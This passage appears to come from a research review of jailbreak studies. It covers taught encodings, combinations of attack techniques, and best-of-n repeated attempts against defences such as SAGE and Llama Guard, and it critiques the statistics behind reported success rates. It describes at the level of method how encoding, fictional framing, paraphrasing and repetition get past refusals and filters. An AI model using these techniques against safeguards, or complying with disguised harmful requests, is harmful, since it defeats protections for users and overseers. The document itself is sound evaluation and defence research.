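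Taught encodings beat the older ones by 31 to 65 points. They also had more attempts, but that explains only part of the gap. Huang and colleagues report that a single attempt with a taught encoding beat the other methods on most models.

The low rates in the last column are harder to reconcile with Huang's control, in which a pool of 20 single rules did about as well as the chains. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20.9% from 11 encodings works out to about 2% each if their successes were independent. Nine more encodings of the same quality would raise the total to only about 35%, far below 83.8%. A pool's success therefore depends on more than the number of encodings in it. The rest of the difference could come from better rules among those Huang added, fuller explanations in the prompt, encoding the reply as well, or more lenient judging. Neither paper separates these causes.

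### Does success rise with model strength?

Huang and colleagues conclude that bijection learning works better on more capable models. They ran a smaller test with 35 requests and six attempts each, varying the difficulty of the encoding. They compared the success rates with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the questions encoded the same way. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the attack's peak success rate was higher against the stronger model.

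The larger test only partly supports this conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate of the five models, as the conclusion predicts. But Claude 3 Opus had a lower rate than the weaker Claude 3 Haiku with the same number of attempts, and GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-4o mini despite four more attempts. In a set of 35 requests, each one changes the rate by almost 3 percentage points, so small differences between peaks in that test could easily be due to chance. Differences in the models' safety training could also matter as much as differences in their ability.

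The change within each model is more convincing. When an encoding altered only a few letters, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could read the requests and often refused them. As more letters changed, refusals fell towards zero and success rose. With still more changes, the models could no longer follow the encoding and wrote nonsense, so success also fell to zero. Attacks therefore worked best on text that a model could still follow but no longer reliably refused. A more capable model can follow harder encodings, so attacks on it work best with harder encodings, but their highest success rate doesn't necessarily increase. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't follow the hardest encodings, though Huang and colleagues expect later models to learn some of them.

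Mismatched generalisation would explain this pattern, since refusals become less frequent as text becomes less like familiar English. Huang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that translating the encoding uses up capacity the model needs to recognise harm.

They also tested Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect. They placed filters before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran six attempts per request. Without filters, 73.8% of requests succeeded. A filter based on GPT-4o mini lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless encoded requests. One based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of the harmless requests. The last filter used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, so it was as capable as the model it protected. It blocked no harmless requests,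 but it lowered the success rate by only 10 points and tripled the number of model calls.

### Later tests and the retirement of the models

Most of the models in these studies are no longer available to developers. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, though paying users of its chat service can still use Opus. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported, and plans to shut off developers' access to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. After that, it will be hard to check the 2024 rates on the original models.

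Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning Huang's random chains on newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 cipher jailbreaks, several with more than one layer, on Claude models up to Opus 4.6. But they measured how accurately the models answered harmless biology questions, so their results don't show how often the models would comply with harmful requests.

Bijection learning has had more follow-up. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested it on three small open models with 100 HarmBench requests, trying 36 settings on each. Results varied widely between settings. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting.

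Those Mistral figures are weak evidence about encoding, however, because Mistral-7B evidently complied with many plainly worded requests. The best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the model received its requests in plain English. Settings of this kind together succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests, while no setting that changed any letters succeeded on more than 28%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17%, and all 36 settings together succeeded on 43%.

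Newer commercial models are still vulnerable to some taught encodings. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that a letter substitution explained in the prompt raised harmful compliance from 2.3% to 43.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0% to 12.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports successes on both models. These attacks resemble bijection learning but use different prompts and scoring, so comparing their success rates with the 2024 rates can't show how much models have improved.

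CipherChat, an older method that holds the conversation in a cipher, has widely varying success rates on newer models. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, but did on about 30% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro. On Grok 4.1, 8% of the replies were successes with GPT-4o as the judge, while a safety classifier marked 49% as harmful.

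## Do combinations beat their parts? Two experiments from 2026

Huang's random chains of encodings did about as well as a pool of single encodings, but pooled results can't show whether a particular combination beats the techniques in it. Two papers from spring 2026 compared combinations with their parts more directly, with seemingly conflicting results. In April, Shida and colleagues reported that combining three devices raised attack success on an open OpenAI model from 14.3% to 71.4%. A month later, *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) tested every ordered pair of 12 techniques and found that few pairs did better than their stronger member.

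### What a combination has to beat

Written as a formula, synergy between techniques A and B means that

ASR(A with B) > max(ASR(A), ASR(B)).

Trying the parts one after another is a tougher baseline than using the best single part, and the difference can be large. When Maple and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B with three styles of persuasive prompt, the best style succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

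A third possible baseline is the sum of the separate effects. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used it to study harmless programming tasks. They asked models to solve 164 problems while following an output format, playing a persona and responding to urgent wording, and calculated

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃).

Here Y₀ is the share of problems solved with a plain prompt, each Δ is the change caused by one demand alone, and Y is the share solved with all three. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% with a plain prompt. For one set of demands, adding the separate changes to that figure gave a prediction of 85.4%, but the model solved 73.2%. That is 12.2 points below the prediction but only 0.6 points below the plain prompt, so whether the combination did harm depends on which of the two is the baseline. Claims that combining jailbreak techniques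 helps depend on the baseline in the same way.

### Every ordered pair of 12 techniques

Three of the 12 techniques in Bugnot and colleagues' experiment disguise the text of a request by translating it, enciphering it, or scattering symbols among its letters. The paper calls only the last of these "obfuscation". Another technique rewords the request, and most of the rest frame it, for example as part of a story or as a task for an expert.

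The order of two techniques can matter, so 12 techniques give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. The researchers applied each pair to the 520 AdvBench requests and sent the results to deepseek-chat, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-turbo. A language model did all the rewriting, with separate instructions for each technique, applying the second technique to the output of the first. A reply counted as a success only if one automated judge found it unsafe and another found that it did what the original request asked.

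A pair then had to pass two tests. The first, completeness, required both changes to be present in the final prompt. Suppose the first technique turns "feed the cat" into "fe#ed th$e ca&t" and the second puts it into a story. If the rewriting model tidies up the spelling, only the story remains, and any success is due to the story alone. Classifiers checked each prompt for both changes. The researchers then dropped every pair that had fewer complete prompts than the median for that model (134 of 520 for deepseek-chat).

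The second test, validity, is the synergy condition above. The pair must succeed more often than either technique does alone.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair improved on its parts across all three models. The next table shows what some techniques achieved alone.

| Technique used alone | deepseek-chat | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4-turbo |
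|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Symbols among the letters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all techniques except fictional framing | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Fictional framing accounts for most of the apparent gains. When it followed a weak technique, the pair often did much better than the weak technique alone, but consistently did worse than fictional framing alone.

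The paper isn't fully consistent on this point. Its discussion cites a pair that includes fictional framing as an example of synergy, and one of its tables lists another such pair as a gain on all three models. That table would contradict the main findings unless it compares the pair only with its weaker technique.

Scattering symbols through the request first usually ruined the combination, and many such pairs had no complete prompts. Bugnot and colleagues think the damaged text disrupted the second rewrite. But the published counts would look the same if the second rewrite had removed the symbols.

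Framing techniques were easier to combine. When one that feeds the model false premises was paired with another technique, both changes remained in about 420 of 520 prompts on average. One group of pairs, which combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with various kinds of disguise or rewording, kept both changes in an average of 338 prompts but succeeded on only 0.76% of them.

### Limits of the 132-pair experiment

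Bugnot and colleagues calculated the 5% to 14% figure from all 132 pairs, including the roughly half they had already excluded for low completeness. Among the pairs that reached the second test, therefore, about 10% to 28% beat their parts.

The second test also doesn't account for the size of the gain. Two techniques had success rates of 0.0% on both GPT models, so a pair made from them could pass with a single success. If every pair were only as good as its best part, nearly half would still pass by chance. Far fewer passed, which suggests that most combinations were worse than their best part.

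A more serious problem is that the researchers calculated a pair's success rate only on requests where both changes survived, but calculated the rates for single techniques on all 520. For example, if half the requests are short and half are long, and technique A succeeds on 20% of the short ones and none of the long ones, its overall rate is 10%. If both changes survive only in short requests and technique B adds nothing, the pair's rate will be 20%, and it will appear to double A's rate. The mismatch could also hide a real gain.

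Scoring the pair and its parts on the same requests would solve this. Jadhav and colleagues compared prompts that way, using McNemar's test, which ignores items on which both methods had the same outcome. If b requests succeed only with the pair and c succeed only with the single technique, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). A large value means that the split between b and c is too uneven for chance to be a good explanation.

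Failures are hard to interpret because a language model did the rewriting. A program applies a cipher the same way every time, but a language model can make mistakes in the cipher or change a request's meaning while putting it into a story. Some pairs may have failed because of bad rewriting rather than because the target model recognised the harm. The completeness checks were also imperfect. The classifiers were right on about 92% of hand-labelled examples, so if their errors were independent, at least one of the two verdicts on a prompt would be wrong about 16% of the time.

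The researchers deliberately chose models that block direct requests but don't consistently block weak techniques. This let them observe interactions, but the share of useful pairs could be quite different on newer models. They tested only chains of two techniques, in a fixed order, without adjusting the prompt after a refusal. An attacker who revises the prompt after each reply might find combinations that they missed.

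### Seven harm categories on gpt-oss-20b

Shida and colleagues tested one combination of three devices: a layout that sets contrasting answers side by side, an expert role, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. None encodes the request, so the experiment is mainly evidence about framing and formatting. The model tested was gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it gave safe replies to 96% to 98% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, depending on the type of harm.

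One device alone had a success rate of 14.3%. The three pairs had rates of 28.6%, 42.9% and 71.4%, and all three devices together also reached 71.4%. Adding the third device to the best pair therefore made no measurable difference.

All of these rates are multiples of one seventh. The paper describes 70 prompts, ten in each of seven harm categories, but its results table counts successful categories. The headline rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is therefore a rise from one of the seven categories to five.

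The paper doesn't explain how the replies to ten prompts were combined into one result for each category. If a category counted as a success when any one of its ten prompts succeeded, and successes were equally likely and independent, a rate of one category in seven would correspond to about 1.5% of individual prompts, and five in seven to about 12%. That would still be a large relative increase, but it would not mean that 71.4% of requests succeeded.

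Seven results per condition are also too few to rule out chance. Treating the categories as independent samples gives this table.

| | Successful categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 | 6 |
| All three devices | 5 | 2 |

Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the six successes had fallen at random among the 14 results. The chance that one device would get one success or none is

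[C(7,1) × C(7,5) + C(7,0) × C(7,6)] / C(14,6) = (147 + 7) / 3003 ≈ 0.051.

An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before treating a difference as established.

Both conditions used the same seven categories, so a paired test fits the design better, but its result is no stronger. In the most favourable case, the category that succeeded with one device also succeeded with three, and four other categories changed, all in the same direction. The exact version of McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, the probability that four coin tosses all land the same way. The published table doesn't support the reading that the researchers scored all 70 prompts separately. If they did, and successes rose from 10 to 50, chance would be a very poor explanation.

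Even a reliable increase wouldn't establish synergy, because the paper gives no separate results for the other two devices. If one of them alone had succeeded in five categories, the combination would have done no better than that device. The comparison with "individual methods" uses only the one device that Shida and colleagues reported alone.

### Did the extra tasks overload the model?

Shida and colleagues attribute their result to overload. In their account, a model has limited capacity for reasoning, and each obfuscation technique gives it another task, until it can no longer keep track of which instructions take priority. They expect longer reasoning to help little, since the extra tasks can use up the added capacity too.

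They did not measure this directly. They recorded whether a reply contained harmful content, but not how much the model reasoned about safety or whether it noticed the harm. The devices could also have worked in other ways. An expert role gives the model an excuse to answer, and asking it to assess an answer implies that it will give one. A better test would replace these devices with harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as sorting a list of cities. If refusals fell by as much, overload would be a more convincing explanation.

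It is also unclear whether the instruction hierarchy, which tells a model to put system messages above user messages, failed. OpenAI tests the hierarchy by making the two kinds of message conflict, but Shida and colleagues describe no conflicting system message in their role-play experiment. The attacks that succeeded could be ordinary failures to refuse. gpt-oss-20b does have a weakness in following the hierarchy. In one of OpenAI's tests, it followed the system message 64% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

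Other experiments give the overload account some support. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that long prompts with several tasks reduced refusals from 21.5% to 4.0% on one DeepSeek model and from 29.2% to 0.6% on a larger one. However, the long prompts differed from the short ones in content as well as workload. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found more direct evidence. In models including gpt-oss-20b, an internal signal linked to refusal weakened as harmless reasoning grew longer.

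If a model is simply short of reasoning capacity, letting it reason more should help. However, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss models did not make them more resistant to its attacks. This fits Shida and colleagues' prediction that extra reasoning won't help, but it also makes the limited-budget explanation harder to test. If changing the budget in either direction doesn't change the outcome, something else may be responsible.

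Extra demands also don't overload every model on harmless tasks. In the programming experiment, combinations of format, persona and urgency did worse than the sum of their separate effects by an average of 4.2 points on GPT-4o and 7.6 points on GPT-4o-mini. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such loss. o3-mini, a reasoning model like gpt-oss-20b, scored much higher when the prompt required a structured format. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning may separate solving a problem from formatting the answer, though o3-mini's score with a plain prompt was oddly low.

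A rival explanation is that the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared the internal activity of open models on harmful requests and matched harmless ones. It measured how strongly the difference appeared while the model read the request, and again at the point where its reply begins.

In successful role-play attacks on three of the models, the difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests kept about 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength at the start of the reply. The models' activity therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the models complied.

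This is hard to reconcile with the version of the overload account in which a model handling many tasks fails to detect harm. It is compatible with a version in which the model detects the harm but the other instructions prevent that from affecting the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues also restored refusals by artificially changing this internal activity, so the activity at the start of the reply does influence whether the model refuses. However, their prompts used role play and stated the request openly, and they did not test gpt-oss-20b or deliberately vary the number of tasks.

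### Chosen combinations and exhaustive ones

The two main experiments are easier to reconcile when we consider how the researchers chose their combinations. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, including many that nobody would expect to work, so their result describes a typical combination. Shida and colleagues tested devices they had chosen to work together, and Wei and colleagues also chose their successful 2023 combinations by hand. If one pair in ten is useful, someone with a good sense of which techniques fit together can find it, and a paper about that pair will report a large gain.

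Chowdhury and colleagues give better evidence that well-matched parts can reinforce each other. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight ways of including or omitting them. They kept the wording and order of the remaining parts the same, and no language model rewrote anything between steps.

The scenario and instructions together produced a harmful compliance rate 38.4 points higher than the instructions alone and 53.7 points higher than the scenario alone, averaged across four open models, two request sets and four versions of the prompt. Adding the persona to both raised the rate by another 12.4 points.

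These parts came from prompts written as a whole, though, and a part may do little alone because it makes little sense without the rest, whereas a translation or a cipher is a complete technique. Experiments that take apart a working prompt are therefore more likely to find synergy than experiments that join separate techniques.

The results also differ because the experiments used different baselines. Bugnot and colleagues required a pair to beat both of its members, whereas Shida and colleagues compared their combination with one technique. By the second standard, many of the pairs that added fictional framing to a weak technique would have looked like large improvements. The first standard can't be applied to gpt-oss-20b because results for two of the three individual techniques are missing.

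Differences between models may explain some of the remaining discrepancy. No pair in the larger experiment helped on all three models, so a combination that works on gpt-oss-20b may well fail on other models. Likewise, the low share of useful pairs on the three older models doesn't show that the result on gpt-oss-20b is wrong.

Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested more models and separated two kinds of combination. Their method puts a request in a persuasive context and also disguises its key words, sometimes with two obfuscations applied to the same word. They removed one part of the method at a time and tested 11 models on 100 requests each.

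Removing the stacked obfuscations made little difference to the average success rate, which rose by 0.7 points. The rate rose on six models, fell on four and stayed the same on one. On gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose from 82% to 90%, though a change of that size on 100 requests could be chance. Removing the persuasive context lowered the average by about 9 points, with changes ranging from a 5-point rise on one model to a 40-point drop on another.

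In these results, combining different kinds of technique helped more than adding a second obfuscation. This suggests that unfamiliar text is not the only reason refusals fail. If it were, a second obfuscation should usually have helped, as long as the model could still read the text.

Models often could not read a request hidden under more than one disguise. Sun and colleagues also asked models to write out the hidden words, and the models recovered them less reliably from stacked disguises than from simple ones. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, misread a disguised request for a cruel campaign about people's weight and instead wrote a campaign promoting gardening for elderly and disabled people. A second layer can therefore reduce success by making the request unreadable, even if it also makes a refusal less likely. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off with their invented alphabets, where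 success was highest at an intermediate difficulty.

Sun and colleagues also report that a varied pool of disguises succeeded more often than most disguises used alone. If the attacker had several tries at each request, as with Huang's pool, that gain would come from repetition and not from combining disguises.

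## Repeating one encoded request a hundred times against a self-checking defence

In the experiments described so far, repeated attempts mostly made it harder to measure what a combination adds. But best-of-n jailbreaking, the scrambling attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced in December 2024, works by repetition. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scrambling with an encoding that presents a request as unfinished program code, and sent the same encoded text a hundred times.

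In tests against SAGE, a defence in which the model checks each request before answering it, a hundred encoded attempts per request succeeded on 67% of requests with one model, and on 22% and 15% with two others. A single encoded attempt succeeded on less than 5% of requests, as did a hundred scrambled attempts.

### Best-of-n jailbreaking

Scrambling a request raises the attacker's chance of success beyond what repetition alone achieves. When Hughes and colleagues sent GPT-4o 500 scrambled versions of each request, 56% of the requests succeeded at least once, 22 times the rate for 500 copies of the plain text. The attack also worked at temperature 0, where replies to a fixed prompt hardly vary. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate at temperature 0 was lower than at temperature 1 by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

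Hughes and colleagues also combined repetition with a long prefix of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Scrambling alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate, and adding the prefix reduced that to 274 attempts.

To forecast success at larger budgets, they fitted the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. Fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli disputes that success follows a power law, because the exponent changes as N grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the variation in the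 chance of success between requests to derive a different formula. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this formula on their own data, but for one model it gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts where they had measured 67%, so they made no forecasts beyond 100 attempts.

Developers can train models to resist scrambled text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a training method that reduced the attack success rate after 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B.

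### How SAGE works

Ding, Kuang and colleagues designed SAGE (*Why Not Act on What You Know?*, 2025) after noticing that models often answer disguised requests they can recognise as harmful. Qwen2.5 7B correctly classified 84% of 500 disguised prompts when asked whether they were harmful, but resisted only 8% when given them as ordinary requests.

SAGE places instructions before every request. They tell the model to check for harmful content, including harm inside an innocent-looking task, and then either refuse with a reason or help. The model checks and answers in a single reply, so SAGE needs no extra training or second model.

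Ding and colleagues report that SAGE stopped an average of 99% of attacks across six models. On Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of a code-style encoding from 96–100% to at most 2%. On Gemma, two disguises never succeeded against SAGE's full instructions, but they succeeded 84% of the time without the instructions for checking and 87% without the instructions for responding. These rates count each attack prompt once, so they don't show what happens when an attacker sends the same prompt again.

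### A hundred encoded attempts

Zhang and colleagues tested the same three models at temperature 1, making 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests. Each 100-attempt result in the table therefore comes from 10,000 replies.

| Percentage of requests that succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, scrambled, 100 attempts | 89 | 92 | 62 |
| No defence, encoded, 100 attempts | 95 | 96 | 97 |
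| SAGE, encoded, one attempt | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| SAGE, scrambled, 100 attempts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, encoded, 100 attempts | 67 | 22 | 15 |
| SAGE, encoded, 100 attempts, useful answers only | 24 | 8 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates of 67%, 22% and 15% as 9 to 68 times the sum of the two methods' separate rates. Much of that multiple comes from repetition, because the sum includes only one encoded attempt. If every request to Llama had a 4.7% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 99% would succeed within 100 attempts. The same calculation gives 83% for Qwen and 20% for Gemma. The measured rates are lower because the requests differ in difficulty.

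With SAGE in place, a hundred attempts per request broke 67 requests on Llama when the text was encoded and three when it was scrambled, although the two attacks had done almost equally well without SAGE. The effect also appeared on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where a hundred encoded attempts broke 22% of requests, compared with 3.2% for one encoded attempt and 2% for a hundred scrambled ones.

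The result for Gemma is the least stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the encoded attack with a new random seed, the number of broken requests hardly changed on Llama (69) or Qwen (22), but fell from 15 to 8 on Gemma.

The last row of the table counts a request only if at least one answer to it was operationally useful. GPT-5 mini, which also served as the judge, graded the successful replies on three levels, from lowest to highest: structure without substance, some concrete content, and specifics someone could use, such as quantities or an ordered procedure. On Llama, 53% of the 469 successful replies were at the lowest level and 12% at the highest.

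Some replies at the lowest level only restated the task, possibly because a code prompt leads the model to fill in a template. A careful human judge would probably not have counted these replies as successes. On the three models with enough successes to compare, useful answers made up a similar share of successes with and without SAGE. The 24 useful results on Llama are clearly more than either technique achieved alone. The eight on Qwen are too few to establish a difference, and the single one on Gemma is consistent with a true rate of zero.

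### Errors in the encoding and the judging

The results in the table come from a version of the encoding that contained contradictory instructions, which Zhang and colleagues corrected partway through the project. Two later runs on Llama with the corrected version succeeded on 61 and 59 requests, compared with 67 originally, so the flaw may have raised the original figure slightly. By then the researchers had fixed the more serious problem of near-identical attempts at temperature 0.

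The choice of judge affected the results less for SAGE than in the earlier case of a 40-point disagreement, which involved Gemma and a defence that paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote. With SAGE, replacing GPT-5 mini with a safety classifier changed the rates from 67%, 22% and 15% to 72%, 12% and 25%.

The evidence that GPT-5 mini judges such replies correctly is limited. One of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and agreement with GPT-5 mini was κ = 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the replies came from an earlier project with different models, and none came from a repeated attack.

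Repeating a request gives an unreliable judge more chances to mistake a failed attempt for a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. They counted at least one success for every request when they judged replies with a list of refusal phrases, for 80% of requests with a trained classifier, and for 50% with a language model given a written rubric. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%.

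### Separating the encoding from the variation

Scrambling changes the prompt on every attempt and leaves it close to English, whereas encoded text looks like code and stays the same each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran further versions on Llama 3.1 8B, using paraphrases to vary the prompt. They also replaced SAGE with Llama Guard 3, an input filter.

| Form of the request | Prompt changes between attempts? | No defence | SAGE | Filter |
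|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, paraphrased | Yes | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | No | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded, paraphrased | Yes | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With SAGE, encoding a fixed prompt raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67, an increase of 60 (95% interval: 49 to 70). Varying the encoded prompt as well added seven more, which could be due to chance.

This is fairly direct evidence that the form of a request affects refusals. The requests, the model and the number of attempts were the same, and the model had SAGE's instructions to look for harm inside innocent-looking tasks, yet the encoding made a difference of 60 requests. The experiment can't show whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and complied anyway.

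The filter, by contrast, was more vulnerable to varied wording than to repetition. Varying the wording of the encoded prompt raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57, while encoding the paraphrases raised it only from 52 to 57, which could again be chance. A filter of this kind classifies the same text nearly the same way each time, so a hundred copies amount to little more than one test. It passed every copy of 10 encoded requests, blocked every copy of 86, and gave mixed results on only four. Each paraphrase is a new text that the filter might misclassify.

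The variation has to change something that the classifier responds to. At least one paraphrase got past Llama Guard for 86 of the 100 requests, compared with 53 for scrambling. Scrambling did better against another classifier, WildGuard, getting through for 93 requests compared with 67 for paraphrasing. Zhang and colleagues had put a step before WildGuard that standardised capitals and spacing, hoping to reduce the scrambled versions of each request to a single text. All 100 versions remained distinct because the step didn't put the letters back in order.

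### Why stopping 99.8% of attempts was not enough

In a separate round with the corrected encoding, 99.8% of attempts on Gemma failed when SAGE was in place, but 12 of the 100 requests still succeeded at least once. With Llama Guard, 95.6% of attempts failed and 10 requests succeeded.

The distribution of the successes explains this. With SAGE, only about 23 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, but they were spread over 12 requests. With the filter, about 444 succeeded, all on 10 requests, or roughly 44 for each. SAGE allowed about one-nineteenth as many harmful answers, but an attacker needs only one per request. The defences were about equally good at preventing that one answer, since a difference of two requests is too small to rank them.

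*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports very low per-attempt success rates for two newer models. Fixed obfuscations succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (80 harmful answers) and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5 (17 harmful answers). Like the earlier rates, these don't show on their own how many different requests succeeded.

A best-of-n count overstates success for attackers who need a prompt that works reliably. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that success rates fell by up to 30 points when a prompt had to succeed more than once.

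### A verdict that changes between attempts

SAGE's verdict is part of the model's reply, and at temperature 1 the model samples a new reply each time. An attacker who resends the same encoded text unchanged may therefore get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer.

Sampling also varies the answers of an undefended model. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation, by using some of it to sample more replies. Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAGE adds variation of its own by lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0 and comparing the effect with and without a defence. They also tested SelfDefend, in which a separate model screens the request at temperature 0. The table gives the number of requests broken within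 100 attempts at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of broken requests fell by 73% with SAGE, from 59 to 16, and by 14% with no defence. The 59-point difference is the extra sensitivity that came with SAGE. The difference was 82 points on Qwen, 76 on Gemma and 29 on the 70B model. For SelfDefend, it was 25 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 8 on Qwen, −5 on Gemma and 2 on the 70B model.

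The model whose temperature was lowered doesn't produce SelfDefend's verdicts, so the change unsurprisingly didn't affect them. The main finding is that removing the randomness reduced successes by a much larger proportion with SAGE than without it. However, lowering the temperature can also change how willing a model is to comply, and on the 70B model the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could be due to chance.

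Running SAGE at temperature 0 might not stop repeated attacks. The attacks here used a fixed prompt, but an attacker could bring variation back by changing the prompt, as Hughes and colleagues did successfully at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that against SAGE.

SAGE also depends on how a model responds to its instructions. Qwen and Gemma opened with an explicit refusal in 97% of their replies to encoded requests. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 33%, and often wrote out the requested safety analysis without reaching a decision. Ding and colleagues had found a refusal phrase in 98% of the same model's replies to a similar encoding. Zhang and colleagues searched only the first 400 characters of each reply, which may explain part of the difference.

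Requiring the model to state a verdict after its analysis weakened SAGE on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would strengthen the defence. On Qwen, the number of broken requests rose from 22 to 86.

### A separate check and its costs

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers screen each prompt in a separate call from the one that answers it, and that the screening call always return the same verdict for the same text. An attacker who resends a prompt then gets new answers only if it passed the check the first time.

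This makes a defence more consistent, but not necessarily stronger. At temperature 1, SelfDefend lost 21 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 59 for SAGE, but it lost slightly more than SAGE on Qwen and 21 to SAGE's 12 on Gemma. Llama Guard lost only 9 or 10 requests on the three smaller models when the encoded prompt stayed the same, but paraphrasing defeated it on more than half. Combining SAGE with a filter might cover the weaknesses of each, but nobody has tested that pair against encoded paraphrases, which broke both defences separately.

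A separate check also takes time and computing power, and it may block harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured none of these effects. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) partly estimate them for a related design in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They added safety instructions to each request, then had the same model review its answer in a new conversation containing only that answer. The review took one extra call and returned a one-word verdict.

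The whole defence raised refusals of safe but suspicious-looking prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these refusals came from the added instructions. The review accounted for only 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker even with a separate review. Bayoumi and colleagues let another language model rewrite each request up to ten times. Success rose from 9.7% with a single fixed prompt to 45.0% on Qwen, and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. In a smaller test of 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies, 41 when it could not, and 11 with a single fixed prompt. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again with new wording, and always giving identical text the same verdict does not prevent that.

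## Invented encodings as a test of what refusal training learns

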